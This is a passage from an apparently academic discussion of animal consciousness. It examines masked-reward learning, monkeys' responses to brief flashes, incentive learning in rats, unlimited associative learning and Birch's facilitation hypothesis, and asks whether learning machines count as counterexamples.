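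Skora's method of checking awareness may hide a weak effect. After each trial people judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in that judgement, even a hunch. The analysis left out the trials on which they were both confident and right. Someone who knows that the symmetrical symbol wins might have a vague impression of symmetry and act on it. The trial is then left out if the impression is right, but kept and counted as an error if it is wrong. This lowers the score and may partly explain the −0.26. But it cannot explain why the 2018 experiment, which used a different analysis, also found no effect. The evidence now favours the view that people learn little or nothing about rewards from symbols they do not notice.

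Hiding the rule gives a different result. In one experiment, 211 people memorised strings of letters and got rewards only for strings that followed one of two complicated sets of rules. Later they had to pick new strings that would bring rewards. When they said they were going by intuition or familiarity, they were right 54 per cent of the time, slightly but reliably better than chance. When they said they were only guessing, they did no better than chance. They seem to have learned something they could not state, but to have used it only when it gave them a conscious feeling about which string to choose.

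It remains unclear whether masked symbols fail because people do not experience them or because too little information about them reaches the brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass* describes volunteers who squeezed a handle harder for a large sum of money than for a small one, even though the pictures of the money appeared too briefly for them to see. Hidden stimuli can therefore affect effort in a task people already understand, which makes it less likely that masking removes all the relevant information.

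### Monkeys that look the wrong way

Monkeys cannot say whether they noticed a stimulus, so researchers have looked for a task in which people do opposite things depending on whether they noticed it. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) used such a task in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. A star flashed on one side of a screen, then a target appeared on the other, and monkeys got a reward for looking at the target. When the star stayed on for 250 milliseconds, both people and monkeys learned to look quickly to the opposite side. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, people said they had not seen it, and both species took longer to find the target than when the star gave no information, because the flash had drawn their attention to the wrong side.

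Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like people, have both conscious and nonconscious vision. Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, points out that they varied only the duration of the star and used only one task, whereas good evidence of two separate systems would need at least two variables and two tasks. He also asks why anyone should need consciousness to look away from a star if people can learn grammar without it. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a person feels what a person feels. He thinks a long flash may simply be strong enough to enter working memory and override a reflex, whether or not the monkey consciously sees it.

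Hampton thinks a theory of what consciousness does could in principle settle the matter, whereas Gutfreund thinks no experiment can. Gutfreund's alternative can at least be partly tested. GY failed the exclusion task much as the monkeys failed with short flashes, but a stronger stimulus made his performance worse. An experimenter could therefore give the star task to monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex and leave the star on for a second in the blind part of the field. In 1995 Cowey and Petra Stoerig showed that such monkeys can locate a light there, but respond as though there had been no light when given that option. If these monkeys were also drawn towards a long-lasting star and never learned to look away from it, the star's duration could not be what matters. That would strengthen the parallel with blindsight in people, but would not prove that healthy monkeys have experiences.

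### Tasting a food before working for it

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have proposed a specific function for conscious feeling. Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats worked more for sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty, and the same happens with hunger. According to *Animal emotion*, Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. When he then made them hungry and tested them without food, they pressed no more than rats that were not hungry. Other rats that had eaten the new food while hungry, away from the lever, did press more. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* adds that rats that have learned to press while hungry press less when full only once they have eaten the food while full.

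Psychologists call this incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine explain it as follows:

1. One system in the brain responds to bodily needs and to what the animal eats. Another chooses actions by their expected outcomes, and has no direct access to the first.
2. When a hungry rat eats, the first system produces a feeling of pleasure. When a sick rat eats, it produces disgust.
3. The second system connects this feeling with the food and stores a value for the food in that bodily state.
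4. When the rat is next in that state, the stored value guides what it does.

Dickinson illustrated the idea with a story from a holiday in Sicily, where he had developed a taste for watermelon. One evening he drank too much wine and became ill. Afterwards he went looking for watermelon again, and discovered only when he bit into it that it now disgusted him.

The theory predicts that preventing the bad feeling during the tasting will prevent the change in behaviour. In 1995 Balleine and colleagues tested this with ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea. They made rats ill after feeding them two foods, then let them taste one with the drug and the other without it. The rats later worked more for the food they had tasted with the drug.

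These experiments are good evidence that rats have to learn what a food is worth to them in a given state, but weaker evidence that they have to feel anything to learn it. A program that stored a value for each food in each bodily state, and changed a value only when it consumed that food, would behave just like Balleine's rats. Ondansetron blocks certain receptors, so it interferes with the sickness signal as well as any feeling that goes with it. The rats that worked for sodium as soon as they were short of salt also seem not to have needed to taste it again first.

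*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* notes a further difficulty for the proposal. The pleasure animals show when they taste a food changes much less than the proposal predicts, while how much they want the food changes a great deal. Feeling would then carry only part of the information that passes between the two systems.

Researchers can test in people whether a reward must be felt to influence behaviour. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass* cites an experiment in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. Dickinson and Balleine could answer that the pressing was a habit, which their theory does not cover. *The value of consciousness* conjectures that rewards must be felt to control complex behaviour fully, and cites Skora's experiments to support a link between learning and consciousness.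 But those experiments hid the symbols and showed the rewards, so they did not test whether people can learn from rewards they cannot feel.

### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that unlimited associative learning is a sign of consciousness, without claiming that all learning is. According to *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, this kind of learning lets an animal form a practically limitless number of associations. The animal can learn about a new combination of features as a whole, such as a striped blue disc, when neither the stripes nor the blue predicts anything alone. It can also link events separated in time, build one association on another, and change the value of what it has learned.

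Ginsburg and Jablonka chose this kind of learning because they think an animal that learns without limit must have a set of capacities that are together sufficient for minimal consciousness. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, these include attention, making information available throughout the brain, holding on to the recent past, and telling oneself apart from the world. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore treat such learning as a marker that evolution has completed the transition to conscious life, which they think first happened in the Cambrian, more than 480 million years ago.

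Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) argue in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* that if unlimited associative learning is a good marker of consciousness, its components should usually occur together in the same species, and people should not be able to learn in this way about stimuli they do not consciously perceive. The failures with masked symbols fit the second prediction, but the theory does not require them. Skora's symbols required people to notice only one feature, which is a simpler kind of learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka do not count as a marker.

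### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch's own proposal, to look for a cluster of abilities linked to consciousness, makes a weaker claim. It rests on his facilitation hypothesis, that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes it easier to use in certain ways. His candidates for the cluster are trace conditioning, quickly reversing what one has learned when a cue changes its meaning, and linking information from different senses. The hypothesis allows that each of these may be possible without consciousness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, accepts that a surprising amount of learning can happen without conscious perception, so a simple ability to learn would be a poor sign of consciousness.

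The hypothesis would be weakened if bees lost the three abilities at quite different degrees of masking, because there would then be no cluster to explain. It would also be weakened if people managed trace conditioning, rapid reversal and linking between the senses as well with stimuli they had not noticed as with those they had, because conscious perception would then not be making any of these easier.

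### Whether learning machines are counterexamples

Engineers can build networks that learn about combinations of features, link events separated in time and change what they do when a reward loses its value. Nobody has shown that these networks have experiences. This seems to count against both proposals, but how much depends on how each one is stated.

A single unconscious machine that learned in this way would refute the claim that no system can do so without consciousness. It would be hard, however, to show that the machine was unconscious. Pointing out that it consists of circuits and numbers begs the question against anyone who thinks that such learning involves experience. But if we assume that the machine is conscious because it learns, the claim becomes impossible to test.

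Ginsburg and Jablonka can avoid the problem by restricting their marker to animals. A marker can be reliable in one group and useless elsewhere, just as feathers identify birds among animals but not among household objects. In animals, unlimited associative learning may require all the capacities on the list because of how nervous systems evolved, while an engineer could produce the learning without the others. But an unconscious machine with this kind of learning would still show that the learning does not itself require experience.

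Machines threaten the facilitation hypothesis even less, because it compares conscious with unconscious perception in creatures that have both. A network with no conscious perception doesn't allow that comparison, but it does show that the three abilities can exist without it. Finding them in a bee is therefore not enough to show that the bee perceives consciously. Birch also needs evidence that the bee loses them together when a stimulus becomes hard to perceive.
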